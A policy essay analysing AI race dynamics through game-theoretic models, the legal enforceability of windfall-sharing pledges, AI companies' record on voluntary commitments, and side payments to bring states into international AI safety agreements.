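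In a continuing race, firms can respond to each other's moves, and the threat of a response may keep them careful even without sharing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continuously adjust their speed. Safety research advances steadily, and if the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is high enough, keeping pace with safety research is stable and all-out racing isn't. If it is low, only racing is stable. In between, the firms may end up doing either.

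Sharing profits seems most useful when the risk is intermediate. Both firms would then earn more if both kept to a safe pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival. A claim on the rival's profits would reduce that loss. When the risk is low, both firms earn more if both race than if both keep to a safe pace, so sharing profits gives neither a reason to slow down. Outsiders might still find that level of risk intolerable, and they would need another way to restrain the firms.

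Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can keep new systems secret for a long time before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Seeing what a rival is doing therefore helps sustain restraint in a continuing race, because it allows each firm to punish cheating. In the single-round model, by contrast, learning that a rival is close behind makes the leader less careful.

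An experiment with human players supports part of both accounts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model also comes from the trailing firm's willingness to gamble, and a share of the prize makes that gamble less attractive.

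### One winner, total disaster, and a prize that money can divide

The single-round model gives the whole victory to one firm. But in Gan's model, arriving early improves a laboratory's chances of winning a commercial prize without guaranteeing it, and every laboratory also has a business that it keeps regardless of who wins. A laboratory with a one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three when all three are level.

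Sharing still helps under these conditions. In an illustrative scenario with three laboratories, the probability of catastrophe is 75% if the laboratories contest half of the industry's value, and 48.7% if they contest a quarter and their shares of the rest are secure. The exact percentages depend heavily on the scenario, but sharing also lowers the risk in the simpler model. Where several firms share the market anyway, however, less of the prize is left to contest.

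The assumption about disaster can make the estimated risk too high or too low, because enmity compares a rival's victory with a disaster and so depends on how bad the disaster is. If firms came to see disaster as twice as bad, an enmity of 0.5 would become 0.25, and the average risk in the base case would fall to 12.0%, slightly lower than with the half-prize clause. If a firm expected to escape half the harm, perhaps because most of it would fall on the public, its enmity would rise to 1 and the risk to 41.7%. Making developers pay for the damage they cause, or convincing them that they would suffer it too, can therefore lower the risk, as sharing does.

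The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to two states that must each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all economically relevant work. Its model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control of the AI, and allows that loss to do more harm than winning would do good. If governments fear losing control enough, pausing is in each state's own interest. Reducing the winner's advantage, as sharing does, means that less fear is needed for a mutual pause to be stable.

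The hardest assumption to defend is that the prize can be divided. Bova and colleagues treat it as something a firm can split and hand over like money, though they suggest it could also represent market share or economic power. Profits can be shared this way, but a state's military superiority or a company's power to decide how everyone else will use the technology cannot. A key question in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage over its rivals. If it could, a payment from the winner would not address most of what the loser feared.

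The clause can give away only the divisible part of the prize. If that part makes up a fifth of the prize's value in the base case and the winner pledges all of it, disaster risk falls only from 22.9% to 19.4% with a dislike of 0.2. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the loser resents the winner's money as much as its power. A payment might reassure two companies competing for customers, but two governments that each expect the other to use superintelligence against them would probably need the power sharing that Justen reserves for the largest bargains.

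## How much must be shared when everyone bears the disaster

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take more care if they come to see a disaster as worse. In a newer model, which first appeared in December 2025 and was revised in May 2026, two rival states choose when to deploy a very powerful AI, and fear of disaster does not make them wait, however bad the disaster would be. The newer model also shows how much the winner would have to share to stop them from deploying recklessly, which is nearly half in the example below.

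### Why the size of the disaster drops out

Both rivals are working on an AI whose value, V, changes unpredictably over time. Either can deploy at any moment, at a cost of I, and whoever goes first ends the race. The AI works safely with probability p, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it fails, the leader and the follower each lose D. If it works, the follower gets a share S of its value and the leader keeps the rest. Their expected payoffs are:

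- Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss from a disaster, (1 − p)D, because letting the other side go first gives no protection. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's therefore cancels D and leaves (1 − 2S)pV − I. Leading becomes the better choice once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)p), the preemption threshold. Above it, each side would rather deploy first than let the other do so, and neither gets the benefit of more safety research.

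In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can hope that nobody strikes, so a first strike becomes less attractive the worse a war would be. In the timing model, the follower has no such hope, because the leader's AI may fail whatever the follower does.

Two further thresholds show how harmful the rush is. The leader's break-even, (I + (1 − p)D)/((1 − S)p), is the value at which deploying becomes worthwhile for the leader, given its own risk of disaster. The social optimum, (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p, is the value at which the two rivals' payoffs add up to zero, with the disaster counted twice because both rivals suffer it. If the preemption threshold is below the leader's break-even, the values in between form a reckless range, in which the leader deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

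### Why a modest share does little

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has a 90% chance of working, a disaster would cost each side 100, and the loser gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then an AI value of about 1.1, the leader breaks even at 12.2, and the social optimum is 23.3. If the AI is worth 5, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower 10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather deploy and lose 6.5 than let the other deploy and lose 10. If the disaster were twice as bad, the break-even would rise to 23.3 but the preemption threshold would stay at 1.1, so the reckless range would be wider.

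The table shows what happens as the loser's share grows, calculated here from the model's formulas.

| Loser's share of the AI's value | Preemption threshold | Leader's break-even | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 13.6 | 23.3 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 16.3 | 23.3 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 20.4 | 23.3 |
| About 48% | 23.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The reckless range disappears when the share reaches (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D), which is 10/21 here, or about 48%. A 10% share barely moves the preemption threshold. It also slightly widens the reckless range, because a leader that keeps less of the prize breaks even later. In this model, 10% is enough only if each side's expected loss from disaster is at most an eighth of the cost of deployment, and few people who worry about catastrophe would estimate the loss to be that low.

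In Bova and colleagues' race model, the risk falls gradually as the pledge grows, whereas in the timing model most of the benefit comes in the last few percentage points before an equal split. At exactly half, the leader has no advantage left to offset its deployment cost, so neither side wants to go first at any value. Some useful AI might then arrive late, but the paper that sets out the model treats this as acceptable, since a delay can be made up later and global ruin cannot.

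The 48% is the follower's share of the market, S, so it includes whatever the follower would earn through ordinary competition. If the follower could expect 30% of the value anyway, a pledge would have to supply only the other 18 points. The social optimum counts only the two rivals. If the disaster also hit everyone else, and their combined loss was eight times that of one rival, the share needed would rise only to 49.5%, because the two rivals' own losses already require a nearly equal split.

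### Paying the rival or paying humanity

In the timing model, the leader shares with its rival, whereas under a windfall clause it shares with humanity at large. Each dollar the leader gives the follower narrows the gap between them by two dollars, while a dollar it spends on malaria nets narrows the gap by only one, provided both sides care equally about malaria.

With such donations, the preemption threshold is I/((1 − t)p), where t is the share given away. In the worked case, the winner would have to give away 20/21 of the prize, or about 95%, to raise the threshold to the social optimum. A 10% donation would raise it only from 1.1 to 1.2. The schedule that O'Keefe and colleagues suggested never takes more than half of any dollar, so it would fall far short. Even 95% would be too little if the loser disliked the winner's causes. If the rival is a state with a large population, a worldwide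 cash payment does slightly better than the 95% figure implies, because part of the money goes to the rival's own citizens.

If the timing model is roughly right, the payments that do most for safety are large transfers between the two front-runners in the race to build the most advanced AI. This is awkward for anyone who supports sharing for reasons of justice, because the runner-up is likely to be a rich company or a powerful state. Giving it half the prize would leave nothing extra for countries that bear the same risk of disaster and never had a chance of winning. The calculation also assumes that the leader would pay after winning.

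### When each side believes it is the safer developer

So far we have assumed that both sides have the same chance of building a safe AI, but each may believe that its own work is more careful. Suppose a state thinks its AI would work with a probability of 90% and its rival's with only 80%. Without any sharing, the preemption threshold falls from 1.1 to −10. The state would accept a loss to deploy an AI that brought it no benefit rather than let the rival go first, because it believes that going first would halve the chance of disaster.

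Sharing the prize equally does not remove this motive. With S at one half, the leader's payoff minus the follower's becomes (calculated here):

(p_own − p_rival)(V/2 + D) − I

With the figures above, this is 9 + 0.05V, which is positive at any value of the AI. A state that believed itself only one percentage point safer than its rival would still gain by going first, because avoiding a one percent chance of a disaster that costs 100 already covers the cost of deployment. The state in the example would still want to lead even if the leader had to give its rival the entire prize, as long as the AI was worth less than about 11.

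Both sides can hold this belief at once, though at most one can be right. In this version of the model, the size of the disaster matters again, because the worse a disaster would be, the more each side gains by making sure that the AI is its own. A serious accident that frightened both governments could therefore speed up the race if each concluded that the other was the one likely to repeat it.

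Money is a poor remedy here because the disagreement is over the facts. Evidence that both sides accept, such as results from a tester that neither controls, would address it more directly. So would sharing safety methods, which would bring the two sides' chances of success closer together. Neither would help much if a government expects its rival to misuse even a perfectly safe AI.

### Deposits and inspections

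The same paper proposes a deposit as another way to make the leader wait. A developer would place a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying, and would lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Unlike the harm from a disaster, this loss falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out.

The paper's formula weights the loss of the deposit by the chance that the leader's AI fails, so the deposit must be twice one side's loss from the disaster, or 200 in the worked case. If the disaster is global ruin, nobody could raise such a sum. But the rule as described is harsher than the formula, because the developer loses the money for any uncertified deployment, even one that turns out well. A guaranteed loss deters much more, so a deposit of 20 would raise the preemption threshold to the social optimum.

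A deposit also works where sharing fails. With an equal split and the beliefs of 90% and 80%, a deposit of 20 would outweigh the incentive to go first as long as the AI was worth less than 220. But the custodian would have to keep the money out of a powerful state's reach, and both sides would have to trust whoever issued the certificates. A state that expected to dominate the world by winning might regard the deposit as the price of doing so.

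Certificates depend on inspection, which can slow the race or speed it up. A leader can take its time if inspection shows that its rival is years from deploying, but a state that is slightly behind may rush out an unsafe system to be first if it learns that its rival is about to deploy. The paper concludes that inspection must be combined with prize sharing, to make coming second tolerable in the last months before deployment. Gan offers some support in an analysis of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because each laboratory gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

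### When a shared danger makes restraint stable

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American think tank RAND, reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar starting point. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models two countries that are each trying to build AI able to do most human mental work. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss c; otherwise, neither does.

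Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the gap between A and B, or 2. If the shared cost c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 3, neither country gains by breaking mutual restraint. In general, restraint is stable when c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B).

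The size of the danger matters in the RAND model because countries that both hold back avoid the danger altogether. In the timing model, someone always deploys, and the only choice is who. The two models give the same answer when the rival is already accelerating. The cost c is then unavoidable, so a country gains by accelerating too, however large c is.

If each rival in the timing model could be sure that the other would wait, each would get 0 by waiting, and deploying within the reckless range would bring an expected loss. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when this holds for two sides that can both agree not to build. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough for a stable agreement, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. This is the same test as the leader's break-even, leaving aside the cost of deployment. One reader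 objected that leaders may hope advanced AI will let them live almost forever, which would make winning worth far more to them and raise the risk needed for a stable agreement.

How much must be shared therefore depends on what each side expects of the other. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 1, moving slightly more than 2 from the winner to the loser, about a fifth of the winner's payoff, would shrink the gap enough to make restraint stable (calculated here). But if a country is convinced that its rival will accelerate anyway, only an equal split removes its reason to do the same. A modest pledge can help maintain restraint that both sides already expect, but it cannot by itself create that expectation.

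Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and add that a country's own conduct influences whether its opponent races. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, considers two parties that must each decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors, and finds that the safety case for abstaining depends on whether the risks of their projects add up. If a second project adds no new danger, a party that expects the other to go ahead has no safety reason to hold back. But each party reduces the total danger by abstaining, whatever the other does, if every project brings its own.

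Gan's model of three laboratories allows for this gradual kind of danger. A laboratory that speeds up makes a catastrophe more likely and bears part of the added risk itself, so the danger does not cancel out. The contest for the prize still explains much of the racing. When racing carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and a pace agreed by all, and when the risk is 25%, it closes 69%. Gan notes that these figures are high partly because the calculation removes the contest before the other cause of racing, which is that each laboratory ignores the risk it imposes on the others. Averaging over both orders of removal gives 65% and 44%.

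Abraham and colleagues stress that countries also need a way to verify each other's restraint, because in every version of their game a country accelerates if it believes its rival will. They assume that both countries judge the dangers alike. If each thought that only the other's haste was dangerous, neither would weigh the risk of a shared disaster when deciding whether to accelerate, and the condition that makes restraint stable would no longer hold.

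## Whether promises to share would be kept

Every calculation so far depends on the winner paying what it promised. But the winner may find a lawful way out of its pledge, or it may be so powerful that no court or government can make it pay. Careful drafting can prevent only the first problem.

### Does a pledge bind the company?

Shareholders might sue to stop a company from giving its profits away. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts let directors make charitable gifts as long as the amount is "reasonable". As a rough guide, the courts use the limit on tax deductions for corporate giving, which is 10% of taxable income. O'Keefe and colleagues found only one Delaware case about the size of a gift, and the court upheld that gift although one side valued it at 15% to 17% of the company's income. O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to uphold a windfall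 clause too, because its expected cost is low when the company signs it.

Shareholders would also have to sue quickly. Delaware courts usually allow three years for such claims, counted from the signing of the contract, and later payments do not restart that period. A shareholder who waited to sue until the company began paying out billions would probably be too late.

The recipient also needs a legal right to the money, and courts often refuse to enforce a promise to make a gift. If the distributor promises something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's generosity, the pledge becomes an ordinary contract. Even if it promises nothing, the *Restatement of Contracts*, a summary of the law that many American courts rely on, treats promises to charities as binding. Courts in California and New York also ask whether anyone has acted on the promise, and O'Keefe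 and colleagues argue that setting up a distributor would meet this test.

If the company broke the contract, the distributor could sue as the other party to it. The intended beneficiaries could sue only if the contract gave them that right. A distributor that depends on the company's goodwill might never go to court, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside party the right to monitor the distributor and sue it for neglecting its purpose. They also suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees.

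### Lawful ways out

A company that broke its promise to share a windfall might not have to pay the promised money even if it lost in court. In *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student examines what English courts could award. If the company broke its pledge before any windfall arrived, the court would estimate the loss from the chance of a windfall at that time, and a judge who considered this chance "remote speculation" would award nothing for it. The court could instead order the company to carry out the contract, but English courts don't do this for a pure gift, and they may refuse when the promise is simply to pay money, because damages are normally enough.

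A company might therefore save money by breaking its promise. Suppose it owes the $174 billion from the earlier example and thinks the distributor has a 60% chance of winning in court. Refusing to pay would cost it about $104 billion on average, plus legal fees, so it would save up to $70 billion a year.

A company that had promised to share a windfall could also sell its AI early. The sale price would count as profit, but it may be far below the value of a windfall that was still unlikely. A company that sold its system for $300 billion would owe at most about $1.8 billion under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule. A buyer that had made no such promise would owe nothing, even if it went on to earn $2 trillion a year. An English court would not undo the sale if the buyer had acted in good faith.

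The law student suggests letting a panel of experts decide how much the distributor has lost, because courts rarely overturn such decisions. But the company would have a strong incentive to insist on experts who doubt that AI will produce a windfall. Pledging shares instead of cash may work better, since English courts treat some shares as unique and are more willing to order a company to hand them over.

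In the 2020 critique *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, Leike, an AI safety researcher, imagines a company that earns $11 trillion in a year and a clause that cost $10 million to draft. He argues that the company could rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape the clause for that year alone, a million times the drafting budget. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule the company would owe about $2 trillion, so the ratio would be closer to 200,000 to one (calculated here). For comparison, McDonald's allegedly spent several million dollars in an English libel case against two defendants who had about £30,000, a ratio below a thousand to one.

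One reader replied that extra spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, because the outcome still depends on the evidence and the judge. That is probably true of a trial, but a company with trillions at stake could also lobby to change the law, or offer the distributor a quick settlement worth a fraction of the debt.

### A winner that nobody can hold to its word

Some people doubt that even a perfectly drafted pledge would make a race safer. Their argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

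1. Keeping the pledge becomes expensive only after the promiser has won.
2. By then, nobody will be able to make the winner pay.
3. A winner that gains by keeping the money, and that nobody can punish, will keep it.
4. Competitors and governments can foresee this while the race is still on.
5. Therefore, they will race as though nobody had made the pledge.

If the winner is a company, the weakest premise is that nobody will be able to make it pay. A windfall is a profit, and a company can earn one only if customers pay their bills, banks hold its money and courts enforce its contracts. An auditor can check such a company's accounts, and a court can seize its property. A company that could ignore every court would probably have little use for profits. The government might still fail to enforce the pledge, perhaps because it would rather keep the money at home, but that would be a political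 failure, not a sign that the company had become too strong.

If the winner is a superpower, the same premise is almost true already, since no court can force such a state to pay. The argument then depends on whether the state would choose to keep the money. It might pay to preserve its alliances or its reputation, or because a share of an enormous fortune would be easy to spare. These reasons weaken as the state's lead grows, and Justen warns that other governments may refuse a deal because they believe the leader could break its word with few consequences, even if they are wrong.

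The conclusion also goes further than the doubts justify, because a promise that might be broken can still reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose the two firms in the base case of Bova and colleagues pledge half the prize, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the winner will pay. The pledge then has the same effect as a certain pledge of a quarter of the prize. With the same mild dislike of donating as before (0.2), the risk of disaster falls from 22.9% to 18.4%, compared with 13.2% if both firms were sure of payment (this report's calculation).

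Doubt about whether a promise will be kept is a bigger problem in the timing model, where each side wants to deploy first unless the loser can expect about 48% of the AI's value. If both sides see a 50% chance that the promise will be kept, the leader has to promise about 95%. If the chance is below about 48%, even promising all of it is not enough. A leader that secretly intends to keep everything has as much reason to go first as if it had promised nothing.

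Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to leave a clause, which is somewhat reassuring, but this applies to firms that are still competing. A firm that has already won no longer needs its rivals to be careful, so it may have less reason to keep its promise.

### Ways to bind the promiser

A foundation that already owns a tenth of a company has the same claim on dividends as any other owner of a tenth, so directors who wanted to cheat it would usually have to cheat their other investors too. But the company could reinvest its profits indefinitely instead of paying dividends, or issue new shares that shrink the foundation's portion. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that donated shares would have to be non-voting to avoid legal problems, in which case the foundation couldn't vote against either move.

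Another option is bonds that turn into shares only when a windfall arrives. These would cost investors less at the start, but the recipient would again have to rely on a company that had become very rich to keep its promise.

An independent trust is supposed to prevent the company from releasing itself from its promise. Its independence depends on who chooses the trustees and who can remove them. To guard against a government seizing the money, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest setting up trusts in several countries, with a rule that stops payments to any corrupted trust. Someone independent of both the company and the corrupted trust would have to apply that rule.

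With escrow, as with the deposit in the timing model, the promiser puts money out of its own reach with a third party, who returns it only if the promise is kept. Escrow can secure a promise only up to the amount deposited, and a company can't deposit a windfall it hasn't earned. It therefore suits states and companies that are already rich.

States that distrust each other could move in small, reversible steps. Justen gives the example of China halting its most advanced AI work without dismantling it, so that it could start again if the United States broke the bargain. This would work only if China could still catch up. Every month of American progress would weaken China's threat to restart, unless the United States slowed down as well.

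Outside inspectors could check whether a country is training forbidden systems, as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear facilities. Inspectors can discover a broken promise, but other states have to be able and willing to respond. A pledge to share profits is easier to check because large companies already publish audited accounts. But the accounts would show little if a company used its best AI to gain influence instead of selling it.

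A treaty commits more of a country's institutions to a promise and makes breaking it more embarrassing. But it binds governments most strongly when they value their other agreements, and most rich states already miss the UN's foreign aid target. Shares and escrow have an advantage over treaties and inspections because they transfer something valuable before anyone knows who will win.

Justen also recommends that governments make smaller promises in the next few years and keep them, so that others have a reason to believe the larger ones. AI companies have made public promises since at least 2018, and their record of keeping them is mixed.

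### What companies told the White House, and what they did

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to accept eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done to meet them.

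Two researchers separately scored every company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the text of the commitments, such as whether the company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

| Company | Share of the 30 questions answered yes |
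|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its results for individual companies imply 17%.

A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have kept its promise without saying so. This is quite likely for security, where publishing details can help thieves. Some high scores are also too generous. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The researchers gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct conflicted with the promise.

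The 53% is a poor forecast of how much of a profit pledge companies would pay. Many of the commitments were vague, nobody was responsible for checking them, and there was no penalty for ignoring them. A windfall clause would name a sum and give someone the right to sue for it. But it would cost far more to keep than most of these promises, and paying it would do little for sales. Reporting what a model can do helps to sell it, and all 16 companies did so, whereas only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme against insider threats.

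Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish proof of how they meet future commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds outside audits but is still voluntary.

### Promises at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sets out the safeguards it requires for more capable models, used to include a promise to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

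This was Anthropic's own policy, so it could change the terms without anyone else's consent. The episode is better evidence about promises to slow down than about promises to pay. The pause was an especially hard promise to keep, because a company that stops while its rivals continue may lose to them. A windfall clause requires payment only from a company that has already succeeded, so competition gives that company less reason to break the promise.

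In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details agreed case by case. Since OpenAI judges both the rival's values and its chances, it could go on competing indefinitely without clearly breaking the promise.

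Anthropic's founders have also made a pledge personally. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that all the co-founders had promised to donate 80% of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company would match staff donations. A general announcement like this gives no particular charity an obvious right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues compare two earlier schemes. The Giving Pledge, which Bill and Melinda Gates launched with Warren Buffett, is not legally binding, while the Founders Pledge commits technology entrepreneurs to donate part of what they receive when they sell their shares. Binding or not, a pledge by the founders covers only their own wealth, not other investors' profits.

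The closest precedent for a windfall clause is OpenAI's profit cap. In 2019 OpenAI limited what its investors and employees could earn, and everything above the limit was to go to the non-profit that controlled the company. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower limits for later investors. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

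Well before the cap ended, the press reported in 2023 that it would rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's “profit cap”*. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would exceed 600 times within ten years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change.

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the arrangement with ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital and gave Microsoft 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued this stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* and said the Foundation would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone.

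These figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. At that value, an investor who had bought in when it was worth less than $5 billion would have reached the cap of 100 times their investment, ignoring dilution from later share issues. The company dropped the cap at about the time it would have begun to limit returns.

OpenAI did not need to break a contract to do this, because the non-profit exchanged its right to the excess profits for shares. The restructuring followed 18 months of negotiation that involved two state attorneys general. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all but one of the Foundation's directors at the time were also to sit on the company's board, and a second was due to leave that board within a year. In effect, largely the same people represented the company that had made the promise and the non-profit that had received it.

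The exchange was not obviously bad for the public. Suppose the caps on payouts to investors and employees added up to $1 trillion. Under that arrangement, the non-profit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion of payouts and everything after that. With 26% of the shares, it gets $260 billion of the first trillion, but if payouts reached $10 trillion, it would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion (calculated here, ignoring new share issues and any milestone shares). The non-profit can now depend more on receiving money if the company is ordinarily successful, but it would receive a much smaller share of the extreme profits for which O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause.

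Microsoft obtained firmer terms in the same deal. It keeps access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI models, through 2032, and an independent panel must verify that a model is AGI. Microsoft could insist on a fixed date and independent verification because it had something OpenAI needed. As of late 2026, no leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause.

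## Paying states to join a safety agreement

Governments can offer another state benefits in exchange for joining a safety agreement. This is a firmer bargain than a windfall clause, in which a company promises money it may never owe and asks for nothing definite in return. If the joining state breaks the agreement, the governments providing the benefits can withhold them, and if they fail to provide the benefits, the joining state can stop complying.

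### Why a state may stay out

An agreement that limits dangerous AI work makes a catastrophe less likely everywhere, so a government that stays out still gets most of the safety benefit. It also keeps what it would have to give up by joining, such as a national AI programme, sales of chip-making machines, or lax rules that attract foreign developers.

A side payment can persuade a state to join when it would otherwise refuse. Suppose joining costs a state 10. Its compliance makes a disaster slightly less likely, which lowers its own expected loss by 4. Joining leaves it 6 worse off, so it refuses. But its compliance also protects other countries, and the leading AI state values that protection at 20. Any payment between 6 and 20 leaves both better off. If they settle on 13, each gains 7.

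The payment works only if outsiders don't get the full amount too. If the leading state gave 13 to every country, a state deciding whether to join would have 13 outside the agreement and 7 inside it, so it would stay out. If outsiders received half as much as members, the leading state would have to raise its offer to members to 12 to make joining worthwhile. If they received more than 70% as much, it would have to offer more than 20, and it would do better to drop the scheme.

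The leading state also has to guess how much to offer. A government can exaggerate what joining would cost it, or start an AI programme mainly so that others will pay it to stop. The rich countries may also disagree about who should pay. If a state needed a payment of 6 to join, and four rich countries each gained 5 from its participation, none would pay the 6 alone, although together they would gain 20.

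A threat can also get a state to join. A state that would lose 7 by staying out, perhaps because other countries would stop selling it chips, would join as readily as one that would receive 7 for joining. But the paid state would end up 1 better off than before, while the threatened state would end up 6 worse off and have good reason to leave as soon as it found another chip supplier.

### What four proposals offer

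Proposals for AI agreements combine payments and threats in different ways. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic allies. Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed an international body that would certify whether states meet safety standards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews that scheme and others, and recommends its own treaty. The most restrictive design is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a full draft text and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

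| Proposal | What members must do | What members get | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulate frontier AI at home and keep high-risk systems from non-members | A choice of subsidised access, computing capacity, training or cash | Loss of advanced chips and frontier systems |
| Certification scheme | Meet international standards and restrict AI trade with uncertified states | AI trade with other certified states | Restrictions on that trade |
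| Conditional AI safety treaty | Audit the largest AI projects and pause those with unacceptable risks | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Ban large training runs and some research, and open large chip clusters to inspection | Continued use and purchase of AI chips | No chips from members, and possibly sanctions or force |

Chips for Peace is the only one of the four with a definite duty to share. The states that stand to gain most from frontier AI would have to fund programmes for other members, especially poorer ones. O'Keefe wants the recipients to say what they would find attractive and to help shape the whole package from the start. One reason is that some people in poorer countries feel the benefit programmes of earlier bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), fell short of their promises.

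Joining would cost some states much more than others. Each state's own laws would still govern models without dangerous capabilities, so a country with no frontier developer would mainly have to monitor its large data centres and help enforce export controls. A modest package of benefits might cover those costs. The Netherlands would want more because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, would lose sales.

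The coalition could punish cheating because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. Members would write common standards into their own laws, and international experts and other members would check how well each state enforced them. The coalition could expel a state that failed to enforce the standards and cut off its access to frontier chips and software.

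Expulsion works badly if the state can keep what it has received. Suppose the state in the example gets chips worth 8 when it joins. If it stays, it is 2 better off than outside the agreement. If it leaves and takes the chips, it is 8 better off. If it instead received a service worth 8 that ended when it left, it would do better to stay. O'Keefe therefore considers it crucial that benefits be useful to recipients but end if they defect. He also warns that money has been a persistent problem in multilateral arms control, and that such a coalition would probably need a large budget.

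The certification scheme relies on trade instead. According to Scholefield and colleagues, its designers drew on a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties had been more effective when they concerned trade or finance and included means of enforcement. This supports the scheme only loosely, because the scheme would use the threat of trade measures to enforce a treaty about safety.

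Such a scheme would also struggle to get started, because members must restrict AI trade with non-members and so lose some trade themselves. Suppose the state in the example has AI trade worth 12, and the restrictions are a complete ban. If certified countries account for half of that trade, the state loses 6 whether it joins or not, so the original shortfall of 6 still makes joining the worse choice. Joining is better only if certified countries account for more than three-quarters of its AI trade. Scholefield and colleagues think the incentive would be powerful if the United States and China took part, but the scheme gives those two countries little reason to join.

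Their own treaty would let AI development above a set amount of computing power continue only if government safety institutes found the risk acceptable. They consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising incentives for joining, but the treaty's recommended provisions include neither. Negotiators would have to agree on these incentives after accepting the treaty's duties in principle, or reopen the duties to settle the incentives.

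Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, members could keep running existing AI on chips that inspectors monitor. The agreement's technical body would normally approve members' purchases of new chips and refuse sales to outsiders. Members would receive no money and no right to use one another's models. Most states can already buy chips, so the incentive to join is mainly the threat of losing that access, though the draft's commentary calls it a positive incentive. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member states over the internet under the draft, but Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this too.

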